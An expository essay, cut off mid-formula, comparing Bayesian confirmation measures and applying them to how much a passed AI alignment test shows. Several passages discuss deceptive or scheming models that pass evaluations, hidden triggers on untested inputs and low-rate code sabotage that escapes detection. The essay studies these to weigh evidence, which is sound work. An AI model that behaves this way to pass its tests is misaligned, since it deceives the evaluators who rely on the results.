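# Measures of Bayesian Confirmation and the Strength of Passed AI Safety Tests

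## What does it mean for a passed test to confirm that a system is aligned?

Confirmation theory is the branch of the philosophy of science that studies how evidence can support a hypothesis without proving it. Bayesian philosophers agree that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable, but they disagree about how to measure the amount of support. The measures they have proposed sometimes rank the same two pieces of evidence in opposite orders.

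The disagreement matters in practice. AI companies test their systems before release, partly to find out whether the systems are aligned, which roughly means that they have no harmful aims of their own. When a system passes, people argue about how much the pass shows, partly because they disagree about the test and partly because they disagree about what "strong evidence" means.

Philosophers use "confirmed" in a weaker sense than everyday speech does, so a confirmed hypothesis may well be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) traces the reason to David Hume's observation that, in most cases of interest, many rival hypotheses remain compatible with everything anyone knows, so the evidence cannot single one out with certainty.

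### The hypothesis, the test and the arithmetic

H is the hypothesis that the system is aligned, meaning that it does not act on harmful aims of its own in any situation it will meet. E is a pass, in which the system went through a stated test or audit and the evaluators found no misalignment. A failure is written not-E. E covers only the situations somebody tried, not all those the system will meet.

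Bayesians use three numbers to calculate the posterior, which is the probability of H, the hypothesis that the system is aligned, after the test result is known. The prior, p, is the probability of H before the test. The pass rate of aligned systems, a, is the probability of a pass if H is true. It can be below 100%, since a grader can mistake an innocent error for sabotage. The pass rate of misaligned systems, b, is the probability of a pass if H is false.

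Suppose evaluators test 1,000 systems that they cannot tell apart beforehand. Of these, 700 are aligned and 300 are not, so p is 70%. If aligned systems pass 90% of the time (a) and misaligned ones pass 30% of the time (b), then 630 aligned and 90 misaligned systems pass. A system that passed therefore has a 630 in 720 chance of being aligned, or 87.5%. The other 70 aligned and 210 misaligned systems fail, so a system that failed has a 70 in 280 chance of being aligned, or 25%.

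Bayes' theorem is the same counting done with letters:

posterior after a pass = (a × p) / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

The numerator is the share of systems that are aligned and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass at all. The calculation is shorter with odds. The odds of alignment start at 7 to 3, and a pass multiplies them by a/b, which is 3 here, to give 7 to 1.

The 1,000 systems are only an illustration. A company has one system, which either is aligned or is not. *Confirmation Theory* (Maher 2005) gives the example of a coin that is about to be tossed and is said to have either two heads or two tails. If asked for the probability of heads, a person could naturally answer "one half" or "either 0 or 1, but I do not know which". The prior that a system is aligned is a probability of the "one half" kind. It reflects what the available evidence supports, so it can be 70% even though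 the system already is or is not aligned.

Of the three numbers, b is the hardest to estimate. A system can be misaligned in many ways, and b averages the pass rate over all of them, weighted by how probable each is. The 90 misaligned systems that passed might be 30 out of 240 clumsy ones and all 60 of a stealthier kind. Mayo, in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013), raises this problem for Bayesians in general, asking what probability the evidence has when the alternative to a hypothesis is just "something else", including theories nobody has thought of yet. "The system is misaligned somehow" is close to being an alternative of that sort.

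### Firm and firmer

Rudolf Carnap distinguished two meanings of "confirm" in 1962, as Fitelson explains in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*. Confirmation as firmness is how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, and confirmation as increase in firmness is how much the evidence raises that probability. Philosophers now usually call these absolute and incremental confirmation. For absolute confirmation, the probability must meet a threshold, which nobody sets below one half.

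A system that passes a test can have a high probability of being aligned even if the test did not raise that probability. If 950 of 1,000 systems are aligned and the test is so easy that all 1,000 pass, then 95% of the systems that pass are aligned, the same share as before the test. A developer could truthfully report that its system passed and is 95% likely to be aligned, even though the test contributed nothing to that figure.

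Now suppose a pessimist thinks that only 10 of 1,000 systems are aligned, and all 1,000 take a demanding test. All 10 aligned systems pass, as do 99 of the other 990. Of the 109 that pass, 10 are aligned, so a pass raises the probability of alignment from 1% to about 9%. Even though the test is good, a system that passes it is still probably not aligned.

The same pattern appears in medicine, where a positive AIDS test is incremental evidence of infection even when a false positive remains the more likely explanation, as Hájek and Joyce point out in *Confirmation*. Karl Popper gave a similar example with a die, which Mayo quotes. Learning that the next throw will be even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of not throwing a six from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports a six, but some other number is still twice as probable.

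Maher shows with two examples that neither meaning quite matches ordinary speech. On the absolute reading, rain confirms that triangles have three sides, because that was certain anyway. On the incremental reading, one toss of heads confirms that a fair coin will land heads 1,000 times in a row, even though that remains extremely improbable. Anyone who reads that "an audit confirmed the model is aligned" will probably think both that the model is now likely to be aligned and that the audit raised that probability, so the sentence can badly mislead them even if it is true on one of the two readings.

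Most Bayesian confirmation theorists now use the incremental sense, which is the right one for judging a test because the posterior depends on people's prior beliefs as well as the test result. The statistician I. J. Good, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that nobody should describe evidence as confirming a hypothesis if it made the hypothesis less probable, even if the hypothesis is still close to certain.

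### The condition that every measure shares

A pass raises the probability of H exactly when a is greater than b. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior equals the prior multiplied by a and divided by the overall share of systems that pass. That share is a weighted average of a and b. In the first example it is 72%, so the posterior is 70% × 90/72 = 87.5%. If a is greater than b, then a is above the average and the posterior is higher than the prior. If the two pass rates are equal, a pass doesn't change the probability of alignment, and if b is greater, a pass lowers it.

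Every measure has a neutral value, with scores above it when the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis and below it when the evidence lowers that probability. Brössel's *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* lists this among the few requirements that every Bayesian confirmation theorist accepts.

A passed test can raise the probability of H only if the prior lies strictly between 0 and 1, and some theories of probability give universal claims like H a prior of zero, which no number of passes can raise. Kuipers (1998), in *Confirmation theory*, notes that inductive systems of Carnap's type assign universal hypotheses a probability of zero, a result that Jaakko Hintikka was the first to reconsider.

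If b were greater than a, good behavior would count against alignment. Hájek and Joyce give a case (originally Good's) with the same structure. Someone draws a bird at random from a population of 1,000. Either 950 of the birds are ravens and all but one of these are black, or only 10 are ravens and all 10 are black. The chance of drawing a black raven is 94.9% if there is a non-black raven in the population and 1% if there is none, so drawing one is strong evidence *against* the claim that all ravens are black. The AI counterpart would be a test that honest systems sometimes fail and scheming ones take care to pass. People have begun to make similar arguments about real models. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the OpenAI model's card is unjustified in treating some of the model's "better aligned" behaviors as good news rather than warning signs. That dispute is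 about which pass rate is higher, so no choice of confirmation measure will resolve it.

The more common worry is that a and b are about equal. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked in 2025 whether a deceptive, misaligned model would have produced the same results as those in the system card (the developer's report of its tests) for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. nostalgebraist also suspected Anthropic of testing successive versions of the model until one passed, which would raise b because it selects for passing. One co-author of the assessment replied in the thread that this description did not fit how they had worked. Another shared the main worry and did not think the assessment fully robust to it, but argued that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point, since the team had also examined early snapshots and similar past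 models. This second reply is the right kind because it gives a reason to think that b is lower than a, although it does not show how much lower.

The shared condition also governs failures. If aligned systems pass more often than misaligned ones, they fail less often, so a failure must lower the probability of H. In the first example, the probability of H rises to 87.5% for the 72% of systems that pass and falls to 25% for the 28% that fail. The weighted average of those two posteriors is 70%, the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which a forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as evidence of the father's guilt. The psychiatrist would also have taken a denial as evidence of guilt, on the theory that violence had frightened the child into silence. Dawes held that this is inconsistent, and on the incremental sense of confirmation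 it is. An evaluator who counts a pass as evidence for H, but would have blamed any failure on a faulty test, is inconsistent in the same way.

In the absolute sense, by contrast, a pass and a failure can both confirm alignment. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 systems are aligned, and that aligned systems pass 90% of the time (a) and misaligned systems 50% of the time (b). Of the 120 systems that fail, 95 are aligned, which is 79%. With a threshold of one half, a failure therefore "confirms" alignment, as a pass does.

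### Why no run of passes is enough

No run of passes, however long, can prove H, so it matters how much support each one gives. Observations concern particular facts in the present and past, and as Maher notes, they never logically imply an unrestricted universal generalization. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the corresponding point about AI that a behavioral test measures only what a system does under a finite protocol. Yet much of what people want to know is how the system behaves outside that protocol. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) holds that alignment research has to supply evidence that hazardous behaviors are absent, including behaviors that hostile users, changed circumstances or the system itself might bring out under conditions missing from the evaluation.

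*The Alignment Trap* (2025) formalizes this by proving that for any finite set of tests, some policy (a rule that fixes what the system does on each input) passes every test but is catastrophically unsafe on an untested input. The proof constructs such a policy directly, making it behave safely on every tested input and adding a hidden trigger on one of the others. The result is correct, and because such a policy exists, passing the tests can't make us certain that a system is safe. But the proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a policy, and b depends on that probability.

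Hájek and Joyce explain how a run of passes can support H without proving it. Each instance of good behavior removes a possible counterexample, provided there was some chance of bad behavior in that instance and nothing else relevant came to light with it. A test on which no system would ever misbehave therefore removes no possible counterexamples.

The strength of the evidence from a run of passed tests can vary greatly. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests. The prior probability that the assistant is misaligned is 50%. An aligned assistant never writes sabotaged code, while a misaligned one does so on 1% of tasks, independently each time. A misaligned assistant would therefore pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. After a clean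 run, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.

Kovařík and colleagues call this the naïve argument because it treats the defection rate as known and fixed, whatever the system understands about its situation. The argument is fragile even if the system does not behave strategically. If the misaligned assistant sabotages one task in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it passes all 1,000 tests 99% of the time, and a clean run raises the probability of alignment from 50% to only about 50.25%. Over the example's 10,000 uses after release, the assistant would still have nearly a one in ten chance of sabotaging something. In both cases, the test record is the same, a is greater than b, and the clean run confirms H.

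The statement that a pass confirms alignment leaves out how strongly it does so, and people fill the gap with the phrase "strong evidence". Some may mean only that the posterior probability of alignment is high, which can be true even if the test was uninformative. If they mean that the test itself raised the probability a lot, they still need a way to measure the increase. Suppose one test raises the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, and another raises it from 1% to 9%. The first increase is larger in percentage points, at 40 against 8, but the second multiplies the probability by nine while the first less than doubles it. Philosophers have defended measures that disagree about which test provided stronger evidence. The question is what "strong evidence of alignment" could mean, and whether any claim that a passed test provides it holds on every measure that has a serious defense.

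## What do the difference, ratio, likelihood-ratio and other measures measure?

In the 1620s some Florentine gentlemen asked Galileo about a horse worth 100 crowns. One person had valued it at 10 crowns and another at 1,000, and the gentlemen were arguing about which estimate was worse. A priest named Tolomeo Nozzolini chose the higher one, because it was off by 900 crowns and the lower one by only 90. Galileo at first agreed, but later argued that the two estimates were equally bad because each was off by a factor of ten.

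*Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* (Crupi, Festa and Buttasi, 2010) relates the two best-known measures of confirmation to a disagreement between Nozzolini and Galileo. When evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis, the difference measure follows Nozzolini and subtracts the old probability from the new one, while the ratio measure follows Galileo and divides the new probability by the old. Both calculations are arithmetically sound. The other measures subtract or divide other quantities, such as odds or pass rates.

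To see how all the measures work, suppose 300 of 1,000 systems are aligned, so p = 0.3. Aligned systems pass a test 90% of the time (a = 0.9), and misaligned ones pass 20% of the time (b = 0.2).

| | Aligned | Misaligned | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 270 | 140 | 410 |
| Fail | 30 | 560 | 590 |
| All | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 410 systems that pass, 270 are aligned, so the posterior probability of alignment is about 0.66. The prior probability of a pass, P(E), is 0.41.

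### Subtracting and dividing probabilities

The difference measure, d, is the posterior minus the prior. Here the pass raised the probability of alignment by about 36 percentage points, so d is about 0.36. Carnap proposed the measure in 1950. Its neutral value is 0 and it always lies between −1 and 1, but the prior limits it further. The prior here is 0.3, so no test of these systems could score above 0.7 on d.

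The ratio measure, r, which John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1921, is the posterior divided by the prior. Here r is about 2.2, meaning that the pass made alignment about 2.2 times as probable. Its neutral value is 1 and its lowest is 0. Its highest is 1/p, which is about 3.3 for these systems, but a hypothesis with a tiny prior can score in the thousands.

Many philosophers use the logarithm of r, which has a neutral value of 0 and is additive. If a system passes two tests, the log ratio for both together equals the log ratio for the first plus the log ratio for the second given the first. The difference measure is additive in the same way without a logarithm.

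The ratio r also equals a/P(E), or 0.9/0.41, which compares how often aligned systems pass with how often systems in general pass. The two forms agree whenever the prior is above zero. When the prior is zero, the first form is undefined because it divides by zero, but the second can still have a value. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi note that Kuipers prefers the second form. The choice matters to anyone who follows Carnap's systems in giving universal claims a prior of zero.

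### Dividing odds

People can also subtract or divide odds instead of probabilities. Joyce, whom Crupi, Festa and Buttasi cite, compares probabilities and odds to two ways of describing a journey. A traveler can say that she is two thirds of the way there or that she has gone twice as far as she has left to go. The two descriptions are equivalent, but subtracting or dividing odds gives different results from doing the same with probabilities.

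In the example, the odds of alignment are 300 to 700, or 0.43, before the test and 270 to 140, or 1.93, after a pass. Subtracting the first from the second gives 1.5, but this difference has appeared only occasionally as a measure in the literature. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio, a/b, which is 4.5 because aligned systems pass 4.5 times as often as misaligned ones. Good defended this measure in 1950. It can take any value from 0 upward, and its neutral value is 1. The measure l is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so its neutral value is 0.

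The formula a/b doesn't contain the prior, but you can calculate its value from the prior and posterior alone by converting both to odds and dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds.

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed the measure F in 1952. It is the gap between the two pass rates divided by their sum:

F = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here F, the gap between the pass rates divided by their sum, is 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. Dividing the top and bottom by b turns the formula into (a/b − 1) / (a/b + 1), so F depends only on the likelihood ratio and rises whenever that ratio rises. Its advantage is a tidier scale, from −1 to 1 with 0 as the neutral value. If no misaligned system could pass, b would be 0 and the likelihood ratio would be infinite, but F would be 1.

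### Four measures that also depend on how many systems pass

The prior, the posterior and P(E) together determine every probability in the table of 1,000 systems. The measures d, r, l and F can be calculated from the prior and the posterior alone, but four others also require P(E).

Christensen's measure, s, is the probability of alignment after a pass minus the probability after a failure, so it measures how much difference the test's outcome makes to that probability. David Christensen and James Joyce both proposed it in 1999. In the example, 66% of the systems that pass are aligned, against 5% of those that fail (30 of 590), so s is about 0.61. The prior is a weighted average of those two percentages, so d, the rise from the prior to the posterior, is only part of the gap between them. That part is 59%, the share of systems that fail. Hence s equals d divided by the probability of not-E: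 0.36/0.59, or about 0.61.

Robert Nozick's measure, n, proposed in 1981, is a minus b. It is how much more often aligned systems pass than misaligned ones, here 70 percentage points. Mortimer's measure, m, from 1988, compares aligned systems with all systems instead. It is a minus P(E), here 49 percentage points.

Carnap also proposed c, the probability that H and E are both true minus the product of their separate probabilities. Statisticians call this the covariance. It measures how many more aligned systems pass than would by chance, as a share of all systems. If passing had nothing to do with alignment, 41% of the 300 aligned systems, or 123, would pass. Since 270 do, the excess is 147 per 1,000 systems, and c is about 0.15.

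These measures are closely related:

c = P(E) × d = p × m

m = (1 − p) × n

All four have a neutral value of 0, and s, n and m lie between −1 and 1. Since c equals p(1 − p) times the gap between the pass rates, it is at most a quarter, even for a perfect test.

Suppose the evaluators lower P(E) by making the test stricter, so that both pass rates halve, to 45% for aligned systems and 10% for misaligned ones. Then 135 aligned and 70 misaligned systems pass. The posterior is still 0.66, so d, r, l and F stay the same, but n, m and c halve, and s falls from 0.61 to 0.45.

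Once we know that a system has passed, we should be equally confident that it is aligned whichever version of the test it took. Someone choosing which version to run has a reason to care about the difference, because the stricter version fails more than half of all aligned systems and a failure on it is much less informative. The four measures therefore partly describe the whole test, including results it did not give, and some philosophers count this against them as measures of what a particular result shows.

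### The share of the doubt removed

Measure Z divides the change in probability, d, by the largest change possible in that direction. Before the test, the probability of alignment was 0.3, so it could rise by at most 0.7. The pass raised it by 0.36, which is 51% of 0.7, so the pass removed 51% of the doubt about alignment. In general, Z is d divided by (1 − p) for confirming evidence and d divided by p for disconfirming evidence, which makes both d and Z negative. Z runs from −1 to 1, and its neutral value is 0.

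Nicholas Rescher described this measure in 1958 and drew its graph, but he preferred to multiply it by P(E). Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, derived it from d, s, n, m, c and r − 1 and named it Z. They worked out a formula for the value each of those measures takes when the evidence proves the hypothesis. When the evidence confirms the hypothesis, dividing any of the measures by its formula gives Z. For d the formula is 1 − p, or 0.7, so Z is 0.36/0.7, or 0.51. For c it is P(E) × (1 − p), or 0.287, so Z is 0.147/0.287, which is also 0.51.

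Z, the ratio measure r and the likelihood ratio can all be calculated from how a pass changes two probabilities. A pass multiplies the probability that the system is aligned by 2.2, from 0.3 to 0.66, and the probability that it is misaligned by 0.49, from 0.7 to 0.34. The ratio measure is 2.2, and Z is 1 minus 0.49, or 0.51. The likelihood ratio is 2.2 divided by 0.49, or 4.5, so it reflects both changes.

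Measures of the Z type had a practical use long before most philosophers discussed them. In the mid-1970s Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed "certainty factors" for MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. Their method became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*. MYCIN stored its knowledge as rules that led from a piece of evidence to a hypothesis. Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which Shortliffe and Buchanan defined with the formula for Z. Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, stresses that a certainty factor stood for a change in belief. People often took it for a degree of belief, which is the same confusion of firmness with increase in firmness.

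Heckerman also showed that if a rule's certainty factor stays fixed, the definition makes the final probability depend on the order in which evidence is learned, though the order should not matter. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.4, and a doctor learns one piece of evidence with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of −0.5. If the favorable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavorable evidence comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

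The trouble comes from treating the number as a fixed property of the rule, since the value of Z for the same evidence generally changes with what the doctor already knows. MYCIN avoided the problem because its designers combined the factors with an approximate formula that gives the same result in either order. Heckerman looked for a definition that would make such combinations exact, and every candidate that met his conditions was an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. The one he examined most closely is F, written in terms of the prior and posterior:

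F = (posterior − prior) / (posterior + prior − 2 × posterior × prior)

In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later found that belief networks, a similar method firmly based on probability theory, overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

### Why the raw numbers cannot be compared

The nine measures give these values for a pass in the example:

| Measure | Formula | Range | Neutral value | Value here | Also depends on P(E)? |
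|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | posterior − p | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.36 | No |
| r | posterior / p | 0 upward | 1 | 2.2 | No |
| Likelihood ratio (l is its logarithm) | a / b | 0 upward | 1 (0 for l) | 4.5 | No |
| F | (a − b) / (a + b) | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.64 | No |
| Z | d / (1 − p), or d / p if E disconfirms | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.51 | No |
| s | posterior after a pass − posterior after a failure | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.61 | Yes |
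| n | a − b | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.70 | Yes |
| m | a − P(E) | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.49 | Yes |
| c | P(H and E) − p × P(E) | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | Yes |

With a prior of 0.3, a perfect test would score 1 on n and 0.21 on c, so the scores of 0.70 and 0.15 in the last rows are both 70% of the maximum. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that a pass is strong evidence on n and weak evidence on c. Even a single measure can give different numbers depending on the base of its logarithm, since the natural logarithm of 4.5 is 1.5 and its logarithm to base 2 is 2.2.

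Crupi, Festa and Buttasi list four versions of the ratio measure from the literature. For this pass, their values are 2.20, 1.20, 0.37 and 0.69, and their neutral values are 1, 0, 0 and 0.5 respectively. The four numbers express the same information on different scales.

The important difference between measures is in how they order cases. Two measures are ordinally equivalent if, for any two pairs of a hypothesis and a piece of evidence, both rank the same pair higher by degree of confirmation or both rank the two as tied. The four versions of the ratio measure are ordinally equivalent. So are F and l, because F always rises with the likelihood ratio. No other two of the nine measures are ordinally equivalent.

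Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez give four cases that show how widely the measures can disagree. The evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 2% to 32% in case A, from 15% to 48% in B, from 50% to 75% in C, and from 70% to 98% in D. The probability of the evidence is 3% in A, 1% in B, 65% in C and 52% in D.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Strongest to weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 | B, A, D, C |
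| r | 16 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | A, B, C, D |
| Likelihood ratio (same order for l and F) | 23 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 21 | A, D, B, C |
| Z | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.93 | D, C, B, A |
| s | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.58 | C, D, B, A |
| n | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.69 | D, C, A, B |
| m | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.21 | A, C, D, B |
| c | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.163 | 0.146 | C, D, A, B |

No two rows have the same order, and the orders for r and Z are exact opposites. Case A comes first on r because the hypothesis became 16 times as probable, although most of the doubt about it remained. Case D comes first on Z because the evidence removed 28 of the 30 points of doubt, although the hypothesis was already probable. Cases A and D both rank near the top on the likelihood ratio, which is high when either the probability of the hypothesis or the probability of its negation changes by a large factor. Case B comes first on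 d, which measures only the number of points gained, but last on n, m and c, because its evidence was so rare.

No change of scale can remove these disagreements. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, concluded that many arguments about degrees of confirmation depend on an unstated choice of measure. Crupi (2017), in *Generalized Confirmation and Relevance Measures*, showed that d, the logarithm of r, l and several others belong to one continuous family with two adjustable parameters, so there are infinitely many measures between them.

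The measures agree more often than the table suggests. For example, Brössel notes that all nine satisfy Joyce's weak law of likelihood. Under this law, evidence confirms one hypothesis more than another if it is more probable given the first than given the second, and less probable given the negation of the first than given the negation of the second.

A second kind of agreement is more useful for comparing safety tests. For a fixed prior, d, r, l, Z and F all rise whenever the posterior rises. So when someone compares two passed tests of one system from the same prior, the test that leads to the higher posterior is the stronger evidence on all five measures. The measures' rankings can differ only when the priors differ, for example when two people hold different views about the same system or when the tests concern different systems.

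The measures that depend on P(E) can rank tests differently from those five even when the prior is fixed. Suppose a much harsher test passes 30% of aligned systems and 5% of misaligned ones. With the prior still at 0.3, a pass raises the probability of alignment to 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the original test. A pass on the harsher test is therefore stronger evidence on d, r, l, Z and F. But s falls from 0.61 to 0.48, n falls from 0.70 to 0.25, and m and c also fall. On these four measures, a pass on the original test is stronger evidence, even though it results in a lower probability of alignment.

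## Which arguments fail when the measure changes?

A claim like "the harsher test gave the stronger evidence" holds on d, r, l, Z and F but can fail on s, n, m and c. An argument is measure-sensitive if it is valid on one defended measure and invalid on another. Fitelson compared d, l, Carnap's c and the logarithm of r, and found seven well-known arguments that are measure-sensitive. He called them enthymemes because each omits the premise that a particular measure is correct.

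Donald Gillies, Roger Rosenkrantz, John Earman, Elliott Sober and Paul Horwich published arguments of this kind. Each argument depends on a step that holds for some of the four measures but not others.

| Argument | Step it needs | d | r | l | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillies, against inductive support | Support for a hypothesis is the sum of the support for its parts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
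| Rosenkrantz, on added claims | Adding a claim to a hypothesis that entails the evidence cuts its support in proportion to the claim's probability | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Earman, on added claims | Adding a claim to such a hypothesis cuts its support somewhat | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sober, on "grue" | If two hypotheses both entail the evidence, it supports the more probable one more | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
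| Horwich, on ravens | Evidence that leads to a higher posterior gives more support | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only d allows all five steps. Fitelson concluded, in a passage Brössel quotes, that many well-known arguments are valid only if d is preferable to its rivals. He thought there were compelling reasons to prefer d to r, but had found none to prefer it to l.

### Two arguments tested on a deck of cards

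If someone draws a card from a standard deck and tells you it is red, the probability that it is a heart rises from 25% to 50%.

Rosenkrantz wanted to show that evidence supports a hypothesis less when an extra claim is added to the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that a card is a heart entails the evidence that it is red. Learning that the card is red raises the probability of a heart from 1/4 to 1/2, an increase of 25 percentage points. The extra claim is that the card is an ace, which has a probability of 1/13 if the card is a heart. The same evidence raises the probability of the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/26, an increase of about 1.9 points. This is one thirteenth of the increase for the original hypothesis, as Rosenkrantz's argument requires.

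Measured by r, the added claim does not reduce confirmation, because both probabilities double. Measured by l, it does, but by much less than the argument requires. The likelihood ratio is 3 for a heart and 2.04 for the ace of hearts, so its natural logarithm falls from 1.10 to 0.71. The argument requires a fall to one thirteenth of 1.10, which is about 0.08.

Even for someone who accepts d, the exact proportion depends on how the measure is scaled. Squaring d keeps all confirming cases in the same order, but adding the claim then divides the support by 169 instead of 13. Earman's weaker step concerns only the order, so rescaling that preserves the order cannot invalidate it.

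Gillies was defending a 1983 argument by Karl Popper and David Miller that evidence never gives inductive support. They split a hypothesis into two claims. For example, "the card is a heart" is equivalent to "it is a heart or red" together with "it is a heart or black". The evidence that the card is red entails the first claim. Popper and Miller take the second claim to be the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and the evidence lowers its probability from 75% to 50%. The evidence therefore seems to support only the part that follows from it by deduction, and to count against the rest.

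On d, the scores of the two claims add up to the score of the whole hypothesis. The first claim gains 50 points and the second loses 25, which leaves the 25 points that the whole hypothesis gained. On r, with logarithms to base 2, the two claims score 1 and −0.58, which add up to 0.42, but the whole hypothesis scores 1. On l, the first claim's score is infinite, so the sum is infinite too, while the whole hypothesis has a finite score. On every measure, the evidence counts against "a heart or black". But Popper and Miller's conclusion also requires the support for the whole to be the sum of the support for the parts, which is true only on some measures.

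### Two hypotheses that predict the same thing

Sober's argument concerns Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". A Bayesian can reply that the emeralds support the green hypothesis more because it was more probable to begin with.

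Suppose the evidence had a probability of 10%, the green hypothesis a prior of 9% and the grue hypothesis a prior of 0.009%. Both hypotheses entail the evidence, so observing it makes each ten times as probable.

| | Prior | Posterior | d | Posterior / prior (r) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 10 | 91 |
| Grue | 0.00009 | 0.0009 | 0.00081 | 10 | 10 |

The evidence supports the green hypothesis a thousand times as much as the grue hypothesis on d, but supports both equally on r. Someone who uses r can still say that emeralds are far more likely to be green than grue, but only because the green hypothesis was already far more likely before anyone looked at an emerald.

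Sober used almost the same numbers to criticize r. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi report that he thought a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 was surely a larger change in plausibility than a jump from 0.0001 to 0.001, although r ranks it slightly lower. Festa gave an example in which the hypothesis that starts out less probable should show the larger change. Evidence raises one hypothesis from one in a million to 10%, and another from 70% to 80%. The first has gone from a ridiculously small probability to a noticeable one, but d scores the two changes almost the same and puts the second marginally ahead. The likelihood ratio gives the ranking that each of them wanted, while Z gives only Sober's.

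### One hypothesis and one prior

Horwich's argument is about Carl Hempel's paradox of the ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A white shoe is a non-black non-raven, so it seems to confirm that all ravens are black, which most people find absurd. Bayesians usually answer that the shoe does confirm the hypothesis, but far less than a black raven does.

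Suppose there are 1,000 objects, of which 100 are ravens and 300 are black. If the hypothesis that all ravens are black is true, there are 100 black ravens and 700 non-black non-ravens. If it is false, suppose half the ravens are another color, so there are 50 black ravens and 650 non-black non-ravens. The hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%. Drawing a black raven at random raises that probability to 67%, while drawing a white shoe raises it to only 52%. The likelihood ratios are 2 and 1.08. The Bayesian answer, that a black raven confirms the hypothesis more than a white shoe does, is therefore right on d, r, l, Z and F.

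The claim that a black raven is better evidence than a white shoe is wrong on n, m and c, which are the same for both. Drawing a black raven is 5 percentage points more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the same holds for drawing a non-black non-raven. So n is 0.05 in both cases. With the prior fixed, m and c are fixed multiples of n, so they tie as well. Christensen's s is higher for the raven, at 0.18 against 0.06, but the harsher safety test showed that a higher posterior does not always mean a higher s.

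When the hypothesis and its prior are fixed, d, r, l, Z and F all rank evidence by the posterior it produces, as the ravens illustrate. The measures d, r and Z compare the posterior with constants, and l and F compare the posterior odds with the constant prior odds. Since only the posterior can vary, and all five scores rise with it, they give the same ranking. They can still differ on how much stronger one piece of evidence is than another.

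Crupi, Festa and Buttasi proved a more general result that explains why the other four measures, s, n, m and c, break the rule. If a measure always gives the higher score to the higher posterior when two priors are equal, it must depend only on the prior and posterior, but these four also depend on other probabilities.

Most Bayesians favor the five measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the rule a "veritable cornerstone" of probabilistic confirmation. *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* (Festa and Cevolani 2017) makes it part of the definition of an incremental measure, which excludes n and m even though both correctly distinguish confirming from disconfirming evidence. Brössel, however, counts all nine.

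All nine measures rank safety test A above test B if aligned systems pass A at least as often as B and misaligned systems pass A less often. The gap between a and b is then wider for A, so n, m and c rank it higher. The posterior after a pass is also higher for A, and the posterior after a failure is no higher, so the other six measures rank it higher too. The measures disagreed about the harsher test because it also failed many more aligned systems.

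### The weak law of likelihood

Agreement among the measures is harder to find when comparing different hypotheses. The principle usually proposed as common ground is the weak law of likelihood, which all nine measures satisfy. It says that evidence confirms hypothesis X more than Y if the evidence is more probable given X than given Y and less probable given not-X than given not-Y. James Joyce, whom Brössel quotes, called this "a minimal form of Bayesianism to which all parties can agree".

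Brössel points out that r, Z and m no longer satisfy the law if one of its two comparisons is allowed to be a tie. For a given piece of evidence, r depends only on how well the hypothesis predicts it. If X and Y predict the evidence equally well, they get the same r score, however badly not-X predicts it.

The law also doesn't follow from the idea of incremental confirmation. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi proved this in 2010 with an artificial measure, the tenth power of the posterior minus the tenth power of the prior. That is easy to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity. Festa and Cevolani found a more natural counterexample by treating confirmation as a reduction in improbability. If a hypothesis has a probability of one in ten, its improbability is 10. Their "normalized difference" measure is the improbability before the evidence minus the improbability after it:

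1 / prior − 1 / posterior

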